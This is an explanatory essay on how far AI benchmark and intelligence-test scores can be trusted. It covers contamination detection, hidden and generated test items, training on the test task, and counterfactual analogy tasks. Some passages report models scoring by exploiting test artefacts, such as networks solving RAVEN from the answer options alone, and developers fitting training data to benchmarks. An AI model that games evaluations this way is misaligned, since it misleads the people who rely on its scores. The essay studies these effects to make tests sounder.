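If the published order is more likely than all 99 random orders, the count is 0 and *p* = 1/100. Without contamination, the published order is one of 100 arbitrary orders, so it would rank first 1 time in 100. If four random orders had been more likely, *p* would be 5/100. *p* is the false alarm rate when that value is used as the threshold for flagging contamination, not the probability that the model is clean.

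With 99 shuffles, *p* cannot be lower than 1/100, and someone who checks many models on many benchmarks needs much stronger evidence. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the benchmark into about 50 blocks. They compare the published order with the average of the shuffled ones in each block, and use a standard statistical test to check whether the differences are above zero overall. In one case this gave a *p* of about 2 in 100 billion. The basic version would have needed tens of billions of shuffles to reach that value.

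To check a contamination test, researchers trained a small model on 20 billion tokens of text that included ten test sets. The contamination test detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more and missed all three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies. The researchers also ran the test on several public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was .001, for Mistral on a set of science questions, which they consider borderline because they made so many comparisons.

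*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to open models on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model but one. Some of those flags may be false alarms. The test is valid only if the published order is arbitrary, and XQuAD, one of the benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, even a model that never trained on XQuAD might assign that order a higher probability than a random one.

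Like Min-K%, the test needs token probabilities. It also detects only files that the model trained on in roughly their published form, so it would miss contamination if a developer shuffled the items before training or trained on paraphrases.

### What a clean result is worth

When a method finds no contamination, there may have been none, or the method may have been too weak to find it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of items a tester must check to have an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% rate of false alarms:

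*m* ≈ (2.49 ÷ (*α* × *e*))²

Here *α* is the share of the items that the model trained on, and *e* is the gap between the method's average scores for seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If *e* is 0.5, the tester needs about 100 items when the model has seen half of them, and about 2,500 when it has seen a tenth.

Intelligence tests are far shorter than that, so a clean result on one is weak evidence. On the 35 puzzles of the Mensa Norway quiz, with the same *e*, the model would need to have seen about 84% of the puzzles. For memorisation to explain the gap between o3's scores on the public and unpublished quizzes, o3 would need to have memorised about 21 answers, or 60% of the quiz, and this check would catch that only about half the time. These figures are rough, because Shihab and colleagues found that the formula gives poor estimates when there are few items.

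Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of them on 25 models, and the methods gave the right verdict in 201 of 335 cases (60%). One method compares how the model responds to the benchmark and to similar text that it was certainly not trained on. It did well when such text was available, but gave false alarms when the two texts differed in style or subject. Another has a language model write the comparison text, but a benchmark is too small to train that model properly.

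The third, CoDeC, shows the model another item from the same benchmark before each test item. The extra item should make the test item easier to predict if the benchmark is unfamiliar, but help little if the model has already trained on the benchmark. In one experiment, half the sets of text had been in the models' training data and the other half had been held back from the same sources. CoDeC marked all the sets as contaminated, so it was right half the time. It detected the type of text but could not distinguish the sets the models had trained on from those held back.

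According to Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Nourbakhsh and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in 2026 and also concluded that no existing detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, and they use the review to argue that high scores are poor evidence for it. They concede that a doubtful score does not show that a system lacks the ability being tested.

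### Marker strings

Since detection is unreliable, many test makers try to prevent contamination instead. The easiest way is to put a long random string in every file of a benchmark and ask developers to exclude any document that contains it from their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has such a string.

The string also works as a detector, because no model would produce it by chance. tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026), a blog post, reports that an early version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could both reproduce BIG-bench's string. Each must have trained on a document containing the string, but that document could have discussed the string without including the tasks. The method relies on developers to filter their data, and it fails if somebody copies an item to another website without the string.

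### Hidden items

Other test makers do not publish their items. The organisation that runs a test keeps a private set to itself, but gives a semi-private set to outside companies' models during official testing. The ARC-AGI puzzle tests use both kinds of set.

The distinction matters because testing a model over the internet means sending the items to the company that owns it. *TRUCE* (2024) cites a review of research papers, 42% of which may have leaked data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. The researchers behind those papers had used versions of the models whose terms did not rule out training on users' conversations. They exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. Nobody knows how many of these OpenAI trained on.

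SWE-bench Pro divides its tasks into a public set, a held-back set, and a set that uses code companies have never published. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They add that SWE-bench Pro's tasks are deliberately longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference, and the scores alone do not show how much.

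The main drawback of keeping a test secret is that outsiders cannot check the items. About 18 months after SWE-bench Verified came out, OpenAI audited it and found faulty tests, even though programmers had checked the tasks beforehand. The audit was possible because the tasks were public. If a hidden test has similar faults, only its owners can find them, and everyone else has to trust the scores.

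*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five types of contamination and argues that keeping a test set private deals with only one of them. It adds that contamination is a property of a particular training run, so a test maker cannot permanently certify a benchmark as clean. The developer who publishes the score is best placed to disclose what the model trained on. The paper found no document that addressed all five types, but its categories are hard to apply. Two outside coders who used its manual agreed only slightly better than chance on many questions.

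### Items newer than the model

A model cannot have trained on items written after its training ended. Annual mathematics competitions supply such items for free, and some benchmarks, such as LiveMathBench, release new versions regularly. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the AIME problems from 2024 but none from 2025.

This protection does not last. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks to code repositories and discussion forums, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the next web crawl may contaminate a benchmark that is clean today. The tester must also know when the model's training ended, including any later fine-tuning, and keep the model from searching the web during the test.

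An IQ requires norms, so each new set of intelligence test items would also have to be given to a new sample of people. Pearson took almost a year to test its sample for the WAIS-5. If it took as long with a new set of puzzles, a new generation of models might have seen them by the time it finished. Without norms, a lower score on this year's items than on last year's could mean only that this year's are harder.

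### Items generated by a program

A program can generate new items for each test. Wu and colleagues did this with RandomCalculation, which combines random numbers, squares, fractions and brackets into expressions of any length. So many expressions are possible that a long one has almost certainly never appeared anywhere before. The accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell steadily with the length of the expression, as one would expect if they were calculating answers rather than remembering them.

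Wu and colleagues used the test to investigate other researchers' finding that reinforcement learning made Qwen models better at mathematics even when the rewards, which normally go to correct answers, were random. They found the same on MATH-500, but on RandomCalculation only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve problems it had memorised.

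That is plausible, given how many MATH-500 problems the model could recite. But the two tests also differ in content. MATH-500 consists of competition problems in words and the other test of pure arithmetic, so a change in the model could help with one and not the other. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 to the model adapting to the answer format.

Generated items also tend to be narrow. A program can only produce the kinds of problem that somebody has written into it. A random arithmetic expression, for example, tests calculation but not the ability to work out which calculation a situation requires. If the generator is public, a developer can use it to produce a million practice problems of the same type.

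### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Developers can also keep tests unseen by training the model only on text from before a chosen date. Any later discovery is then a possible test item, and examiners already know the answer.

A few such models exist. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series with different cut-off years, so that economists could test predictions of share prices without the model knowing what happened next. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, trained on about 80 billion tokens of historical text. According to Wu and colleagues, modern Qwen models are trained on up to 36 trillion tokens, about 450 times as much.

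According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder version, which would test whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and much of what he needed was in print by 1911. He had published special relativity in 1905 and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. The system would have to connect these results and find the right equations. Examiners could then check whether its equations gave the correct shift for Mercury.

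If a system succeeded, examiners could rule out that it had looked up the answer, provided the answer wasn't in its training text. That would be hard to guarantee, because libraries misdate some documents and later editions of old books have modern introductions. The examiners would also have to avoid revealing the answer in the prompt. For example, asking for a theory in which matter curves space and time would give away the central idea of general relativity.

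A failure would be much less informative. Far less text exists from before 1911 than is available today, so the system would probably be worse at everything, including physics that was already known. Almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed too, so the test could reveal only exceptional ability.

### Unsolved problems

Examiners who use unsolved problems do not need a secret test or a special model, because no training set can contain an answer that nobody has found. They do have to check that the problems are unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found the solutions in existing papers.

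Since then, AI systems have solved famous problems that were certainly open. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. In ordinary space, a rotation turns most lines but leaves its own axis where it was. The problem asks whether, in a certain kind of space with infinitely many dimensions, every well-behaved linear transformation similarly keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing one that doesn't. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), an internal Anthropic model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

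Another internal Anthropic model produced a proof about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that this takes roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) simplifies and strengthens the model's proof, showing that the exponent can be reduced to 1.9992.

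These results are very good evidence on premise 3, because the models cannot have remembered the proofs and a lookup table would not have helped. They are also direct evidence that a model can do research in mathematics, an ability people value for its own sake, so nobody has to infer it from a puzzle score.

The proofs are weaker evidence of general ability. The models had trained on a huge amount of mathematics, so the proofs may combine known techniques in new ways, as most human proofs do. That takes skill, but it doesn't show whether the skill is fluid reasoning or expertise. The proofs also don't show how well the models would do at tasks where no proof checker can confirm the answer, such as running a school or settling a dispute.

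Unsolved problems also make poor ordinary tests. They have no norms, because everyone who had tried them had failed. Measuring a success rate would require choosing the problems in advance and reporting the failures too, which announcements of single results don't do. Each problem also works only once, because later models can train on the published proof.

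## Practice on the same kind of problem

A model can also do well on a test because it has trained on thousands of other problems of the same kind. None of the test items were in its training data, so searching that data for copies would find nothing, and the model has to work out each answer. Researchers call this training on the test task.

Suppose Ana and Ben each solve 48 of the 60 puzzles in the standard version of Raven's matrices. Ana has never seen a matrix puzzle before. Ben has solved a million of them, which took nearly six years at one minute per puzzle, eight hours a day. Ben hasn't cheated, and the two would be equally qualified for a job solving matrix puzzles. But Ana's score is better evidence that she would do well in a job full of unfamiliar problems.

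Whether practice makes a test score misleading depends on what people want to infer from it. A driving test consists of driving, so a learner who practises for it becomes a better driver. Hardly anyone needs to complete matrix puzzles, but psychologists use them as a sign of a wider ability, and practice can raise the score without improving that ability.

School arithmetic can test either what a model has learned or how it handles unfamiliar problems, depending on how much arithmetic it has trained on. A model that has trained on a lot of it has learned something useful, but its score is weaker evidence of how it handles problems it doesn't know. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model may have to reason through the next arithmetic problem after seeing three, but may complete it from habit after seeing 10,000.

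### Retests and coaching

Psychologists have studied much smaller amounts of practice, because many job applicants take the same kind of test more than once. In *Retesting in selection* (2007), Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues pooled 107 samples with 134,436 people and found that scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. Gains were larger when people also had coaching and when the second test was identical to the first. Other meta-analyses have found gains of up to 0.42 standard deviations, or about 6 IQ points, from the first test to the second. In *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (2018), Scharfen, Peters and Holling pooled 122 studies with 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third test.

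These gains are modest, but they come from a few sittings, so they say little about what a million puzzles would do.

Even a modest gain can change what a score means. If practice raises only the test-specific part of a score in Spearman's model, the best estimate of a person's *g*, in standard deviations, is

expected *g* = λ × (score − gain from practice)

where λ is the test's loading. Take two applicants with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, on a test with a loading of .8. For the one who took the test for the first time, the estimate is .8 × 1 = .8, equivalent to an IQ of 112. If the other gained half a standard deviation from an earlier attempt, the estimate is .8 × .5 = .4, equivalent to 106.

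*Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) found this kind of difference in real candidates. Those who repeated a cognitive ability test gained half a standard deviation. Among people with the same score, those who passed on the first attempt later did better academically than those who passed on the second. But on a test of knowledge, the second score predicted later performance better than the first. A likely reason is that candidates who fail a knowledge test then study the subject, so their new score reflects real knowledge.

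In *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007) analysed the results of 941 candidates who took a high-stakes cognitive ability test. Retest scores reflected *g* less and memory more than first scores did, and they no longer predicted the outcome that the test was supposed to predict. In the terms used for comparing groups, the test was not invariant between first-time and repeat test-takers.

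### Does practice raise *g*?

If practice raised *g* itself, people should gain most on the tests that reflect *g* most strongly. For example, if *g* rose by half a standard deviation, scores should rise by .8 × .5 = .40 standard deviations on a test with a *g* loading of .8, but by only .25 on a test with a loading of .5.

In *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues combined 64 studies in which 26,990 people had taken a set of intelligence tests twice. They correlated the average gain on each test with its *g* loading, a measure of how closely the test is related to general intelligence (*g*). After statistical corrections the correlation was −1.00, so the gains were smallest on the tests most closely related to *g*. They also analysed results from South Africa, where people had taken Raven's matrices before and after training. Gains again tended to be smaller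 on the items most closely related to *g*, with a correlation of −.39. They concluded that practice improves skill at particular tests but not *g*.

This way of correlating loadings with gains, called the method of correlated vectors, has serious critics. Ashton and Lee (2005), in *Problems with the method of correlated vectors*, point out that effects unrelated to *g* can hide an effect on *g*. Suppose two tests have *g* loadings of .8 and .5, and practice raises *g* by 0.2 standard deviations but also teaches people a trick worth 0.3 on the second test. The gains are .8 × .2 = .16 on the first test and .5 × .2 + .3 = .40 on the second, so the correlation is negative even though *g* has risen. Ashton and Lee add that a test's loading depends on which other tests are in the set, so an unbalanced set can produce a correlation by itself.

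In *This method is not fine* (2018), the psychologist Jelle Wicherts objects to using the method on single items, as in the Raven analysis, and notes that it can give negative correlations even with perfect data. One problem is that an item's difficulty limits how much people can improve on it. If 95% of people already solve an item, the success rate can rise by only 5 percentage points, however closely the item is related to *g*.

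The correlation of −1.00 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The studies of candidates don't use this method, and they support the more limited conclusion that a practised score can predict less than an unpractised one. That conclusion holds even if *g* is only a summary of the correlations between tests.

### A million practice puzzles

A person is unlikely to practise for six years as Ben did, but neural networks routinely get that much practice. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) warned that too much preparation can invalidate an intelligence test even for people, who may learn tricks that work only on that test. They thought the danger was greater for networks, which can memorise a lot and exploit superficial patterns. They still considered such tests useful if researchers control how the test puzzles differ from the practice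 puzzles.

Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) is a set of matrix puzzles made by a program. Each puzzle follows one to four rules. A rule combines a relation (such as a steady progression), a type of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute (such as colour or size). For example, the shapes might get steadily larger along each row. There are 29 such combinations. The neural networks trained on PGM were built for these puzzles and were not language models. They received each puzzle's eight filled cells and eight answer options as images, and learned from 1.2 million puzzles with answers.

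The researchers then tested the networks on puzzles that differed from the training puzzles in a known way. These are the percentages correct for their best network, where guessing would give 12.5%:

| What was new in the test puzzles | Puzzles like the training ones | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular puzzles | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Sizes or shades between the familiar ones | 79.0 | 64.4 |
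| Familiar rules in new pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 |
| Rules the network had not met | 63.4 | 19.0 |
| Sizes or shades outside the familiar range | 69.3 | 17.2 |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 |

In the first row, every test puzzle was new to the network and no answers had leaked, but the network had practised on the same kinds of puzzle. In the last row, it had practised on rules about the colour of lines and the size of shapes, but it did no better than chance on rules about the colour of shapes. Barrett and colleagues remark that a person who could apply a rule to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes too.

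Later networks became much better at familiar kinds of puzzles but still did poorly on unfamiliar ones. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) collects published results on PGM. The best network solved 98.0% of new puzzles of a familiar kind, but 14.9% when the sizes or shades were outside the range it had trained on. Only nine of the survey's 32 sets of results cover all eight ways that Barrett and colleagues divided the puzzles between training and testing.

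Barrett and colleagues chose not to give a human score for comparison, because people take such tests without special training, while the networks had trained extensively. In informal trials, people with a lot of experience of matrix tests could get more than 80% right, but newcomers often could not answer all the questions. The human average would therefore have depended on how experienced the participants were.

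### Finding the answer without the puzzle

RAVEN, another large set of generated matrices, did come with a human score, 84.4%. It has 42,000 training puzzles and 14,000 test puzzles, with more rules per puzzle than PGM. A network called CoPINet soon solved 91.4% of the test puzzles, so it appeared to reason better than people.

Hu and colleagues then found that a network could solve RAVEN from the eight options alone, without seeing the matrix. The fault was in how the program made the wrong options. It took the right answer and changed one attribute at a time. If the right answer was a medium black square, the options might be:

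- medium black square
- small black square
- large black square
- medium grey square
- medium white square
- medium black triangle
- medium black circle
- medium black hexagon

Six of the eight options are medium, six are black and five are squares. Someone who picks the most common size, colour and shape gets the medium black square without knowing any of the rules.

A person taking one test would probably not notice this, but the networks learned it from practicing on 42,000 puzzles with answers. The method they learned worked on new RAVEN puzzles but had nothing to do with the ability the puzzles were meant to measure.

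Hu and colleagues repaired the set by changing how the program builds the options. In their version, I-RAVEN, the program starts from the right answer and repeatedly splits the options in half by an attribute. In the example, half the options would be medium and half large, half black and half grey, and half squares and half triangles. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options, and no size, colour or shape is more common than its alternative. *Learning to reason over visual objects* (2023) used the same procedure for a new set of matrices with realistic three-dimensional shapes.

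Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey gives these percentages correct on the two versions:

| Test taker | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| CoPINet, options only | 94.2 | 14.2 |
| CoPINet, whole puzzle | 91.4 | 46.1 |
| SCL, whole puzzle | 91.6 | 95.0 |
| People | 84.4 | not tested |

CoPINet did slightly better on the original set when it saw only the answer options than when it also saw the matrix. On the repaired set, the options alone were nearly useless, and CoPINet's score with the whole puzzle fell by half.

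SCL's result is more interesting because SCL beat the human score after the repair. It is a tiny network, with about 137,000 adjustable numbers, that only chooses answers to matrix puzzles. When researchers trained the same design on PGM, it got 85.6% right on familiar kinds of puzzle and 17.3% when the sizes or shades were outside the familiar range. SCL had certainly learned to use the matrix, so its 95% did not come merely from exploiting patterns in the answer options. But it had practised on tens of thousands of puzzles and the people presumably had not, so, as with Ben, its higher score is not evidence of greater reasoning ability.

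Options can also leak information without such an obvious mistake. On PGM, a network that saw only the options got 22.4% right. On RAVEN-FAIR, another attempt to repair RAVEN, such a network got 17.2%. Test makers can easily check for this by training a network on the options alone and seeing whether it beats chance.

### The same practice for every model

Practice is less visible in language models. Their developers may add questions with answers to the training text, or rewrite ordinary text as questions and answers. They may also try several mixtures of text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct method, in which a program ranks documents by their similarity to a benchmark's practice examples and the model trains on the closest ones. A strong existing way of choosing text needed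 up to 2.1 times as much computing power to match the results. Some of the benefit was general, since models trained on text chosen to match other benchmarks still did at least as well as those trained in the usual ways.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much such practice affects comparisons between models. They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning for use as chatbots, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' reports had begun to mention the practices just described. For each benchmark they fitted

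accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens of text. Accuracy stays at chance until log *C* reaches *c*, then rises at rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy over older models trained with the same amount of computation.

The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. When they tested the models again, the older ones had improved a lot and the newer ones much less, and both leads had shrunk to half a point.

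The newer models apparently led on MMLU because they were better at multiple choice, not because they knew more than the older ones. The usual MMLU prompt lists four answers and asks for one of them. In a "cloze" version, the tester leaves out the list and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in that version.

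To check this, the researchers took two benchmarks that normally use the cloze format and turned them into multiple choice. One was HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the other was the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Neither had shown a significant gap between older and newer models before:

| Benchmark | Gap in multiple choice | Gap after equal practice |
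|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

This is also good evidence against contamination as the main cause. Newer models that had memorised the questions should have led in both formats.

The explanation is less certain for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics as well as how to answer such questions. The older models may have caught up by learning mathematics that the newer ones already knew, so the closed gap doesn't show that the newer models were only better at answering test questions. Either way, the newer models' lead did not come from learning more from the same practice.

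Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created a gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice questions. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups practiced further, the gaps fell to 0.6 points. So practice can produce leads of the observed size, which equal practice can then remove.

Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 at every level of computing, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. After it, the three families scored similarly for the same amount of computing. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured by how far newer models had raised the best score at each level of computing, shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

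Pythia's results also show that too little practice can hide an ability. Without practice, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² computing operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰. Smaller models that scored at about chance without practice could evidently learn to answer some of the questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to altitude training. At the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

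*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) extends the method by adapting each model with reinforcement learning during the test, so testers need no separate set of practice problems with answers. The models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, were quite different before this step and much closer afterwards. This is consistent with both benchmarks measuring mathematical ability, but it doesn't establish that they do, since two tests can also agree because they share the same fault.

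### What equal practice cannot repair

Giving every model the same practice makes their scores comparable with one another, but not with people's scores. The norms for an intelligence test come mostly from people like Ana, whereas the extra practice makes every model like Ben. A fair comparison would require giving people the same practice, and no tester can have 2,000 volunteers do 100,000 puzzles each.

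The adjustment also cannot make the items unfamiliar again. If a test was meant to measure how well a model handles a new kind of problem, more practice makes the test less suited to that purpose. The adjusted score shows how good a model becomes at a task after a certain amount of training, which is useful to a company that plans to train the model for that task. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model will handle a task it hasn't been trained for.

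The adjustment also doesn't correct for leaked answers. A model that has memorised the answers to 21 of the 35 puzzles in an online quiz will probably still produce them after practising on other puzzles, and the other models will not have learned them.

The models must also get enough practice that differences in their earlier practice stop mattering. A model that has already trained on a million matrices will still be ahead after every model trains on another thousand. A program can generate as many matrices as the tester needs. But a newly invented type of puzzle may have only a few dozen examples, and generating thousands more for practice would make the puzzle familiar to every model.

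Finally, the tester has to be able to train the models. Anyone with enough computing power can do that with open models, but the companies with the strongest models don't release the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders can test those models, but they usually cannot give them the same practice as the others or find out how much practice they have already had.

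## Whether success survives a change to the problem

Outsiders who cannot retrain a model can still change the test items they give it. If the model solves an item by reasoning, a change that leaves the reasoning the same should barely affect its score. The score should fall if the model relies on a remembered answer or on a method that works only on the usual version. Researchers call an item altered to test this a counterfactual item.

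Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered eleven tasks, including addition. In ordinary numbers, 35 + 47 is 82. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten. Five plus seven makes one nine with three left over, so one writes 3, carries 1 and gets 83. Anyone who understands carrying can do both sums, but someone who has only memorised a table of base-10 sums can do just the first.

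The four models in the study, among them GPT-4, usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did much worse than on the ordinary ones, with accuracy sometimes falling from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 9 is hardly more difficult than base 8, so the difference probably comes from greater exposure to base 8 in training. But models that were better at the ordinary tasks were mostly better at the altered ones too, and Wu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

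### One analogy in two alphabets

The longest dispute about counterfactual items concerns letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a small, simple domain for studying how people make analogies. Here is one in the ordinary alphabet and again in a shuffled one:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of letters | a b c d e f g h i j k l m … | x y l k w b f z t n j r q a … |
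| Example | a b c d becomes a b c e | x y l k becomes x y l w |
| Question | i j k l becomes what? | t n j r becomes what? |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

Both columns use the same rule, which replaces the last letter with the next letter in the alphabet. In the shuffled alphabet, w follows k and q follows r. Someone who applies the rule but mistakenly uses the ordinary alphabet will answer t n j s.

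The shuffled alphabet requires the same reasoning but adds a step, because most people know the ordinary alphabet by heart but have to look up each letter in the shuffled one. Much of the dispute is about how much this extra step matters.

### GPT-3 against students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared students at the University of California, Los Angeles with a late version of OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 could not take images, so the researchers invented digit matrices, which follow the rules of Raven's puzzles but use numbers. If the first two rows are 2 5 6 and 5 6 2, and the third begins 6 2, the missing number is 5.

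On the digit matrices, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times those of 40 students when both had to write the answer, and 6.27 times when they chose from a list. (If a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly, odds 1.88 times as high mean a 65% chance.) On letter strings, its odds were 1.76 times those of 57 students. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same types of problem. Webb and colleagues had written the digit matrices from scratch, so the answers could not have been in GPT-3's training data. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training for them.

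Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, doubted that the letter strings were new to GPT-3, because several websites discuss such problems. They used the shuffled alphabet above and doubled the size of the step, so that if x y l k changes to x y l b, t n j r changes to t n j a. Webb expected students to find these problems much harder too, but 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on them as on the originals, while GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of problem.

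GPT-3 still did well on the other two types, deleting a repeated letter and putting letters in order. Hodel and West point out that neither requires a letter that is not already in the string.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger set of experiments with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the letter-string problems, they recruited 263 people online, reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, and made up alphabets of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, but the models did worse on the altered alphabets, especially those made of symbols.

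The gap was smaller on harder problems, where the second string also differs from the first in another way, such as having every letter doubled. People averaged 36% on problems with one such difference, and GPT-4 27%. People's scores also fell substantially when these problems used symbols.

Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways. They moved the empty cell from the bottom right to a random position, or replaced the digits with symbols. With 301 people taking part, these were the percentages correct:

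| Test taker | Original | Empty cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

The last column is good evidence for the models, because they found the rule without needing familiar digits, but the middle column is good evidence against them. GPT-4 could say where the empty cell was in all nine cases, so it had not misread the layout. A likely explanation is that language models produce text from left to right, while people can look at the grid in any order. When the empty cell comes last, the model only has to continue a pattern, but when it comes earlier, the model has to work out what belongs before text it already has.

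### The counting objection

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabets also test counting, which language models were known to be bad at. On their account, the solver has to turn letters into positions. In the table above, x y l k are letters 1 to 4, and w is letter 5. The letters t n j r are 9 to 12, so r should become letter 13, which is q. A model that cannot count along the list will fail even if it can work out the analogy.

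A version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one letter and 30 of 60 with a step of two. Neither result was significantly different from that of the people who took the same set, 99 for the first and 97 for the second. Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people. The model used code to look up positions without being told to.

GPT-4's training data ran to December 2023, after Hodel and West had published their problems, so Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a newly shuffled alphabet. The results were nearly identical, which rules out remembered answers as the explanation for GPT-4's success with code.

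But the experiment does not isolate counting, because the two versions of GPT-4 also had different instructions. The version without code had to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length in writing first. Some or all of the improvement may have come from that reasoning.

Lewis and Mitchell also reject the premise that the problems require counting. A person can see that q follows r in an altered alphabet without knowing that r is the twelfth letter. They had asked GPT-4 directly which letter came next in their altered alphabets, and it was right every time, even for letters that had moved. For the preceding letter, it was right at least 97% of the time. So GPT-4 could find the adjacent letters needed for problems with a step of one, but it often failed to do so within a larger problem.

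When GPT-4 could run code, it got nine of ten problems wrong that required extending a string by a letter two places further on. It never used code to measure the step, and assumed the step was one place. Webb and colleagues attribute these errors to its difficulty with counting. The errors could equally be due to its not checking its rule against the example, since such checking is part of reasoning by analogy.

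The evidence doesn't support either side's strongest claim. GPT-4 could solve analogies in an alphabet it had never seen, so it was not just repeating memorized answers. But its success depended heavily on how the researchers let it work. Difficulty with counting also cannot explain why GPT-4 had trouble when the empty cell was moved, a problem that became known after Webb and colleagues had replied.

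### Newer models on similar problems

These models date from 2022 to 2024, and in most of the tests they had to answer immediately. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long workings before answering. A model that can copy out the alphabet and mark its place can easily find the letter after r, so the old failures are a poor guide to what reasoning models can do.

Results on related problems support the same conclusion. GPT-5 did better than people on the text matrices of Haznitrama and colleagues. But that study did not compare familiar and altered versions of the same puzzle, so it does not show how much a given change would lower the model's score.

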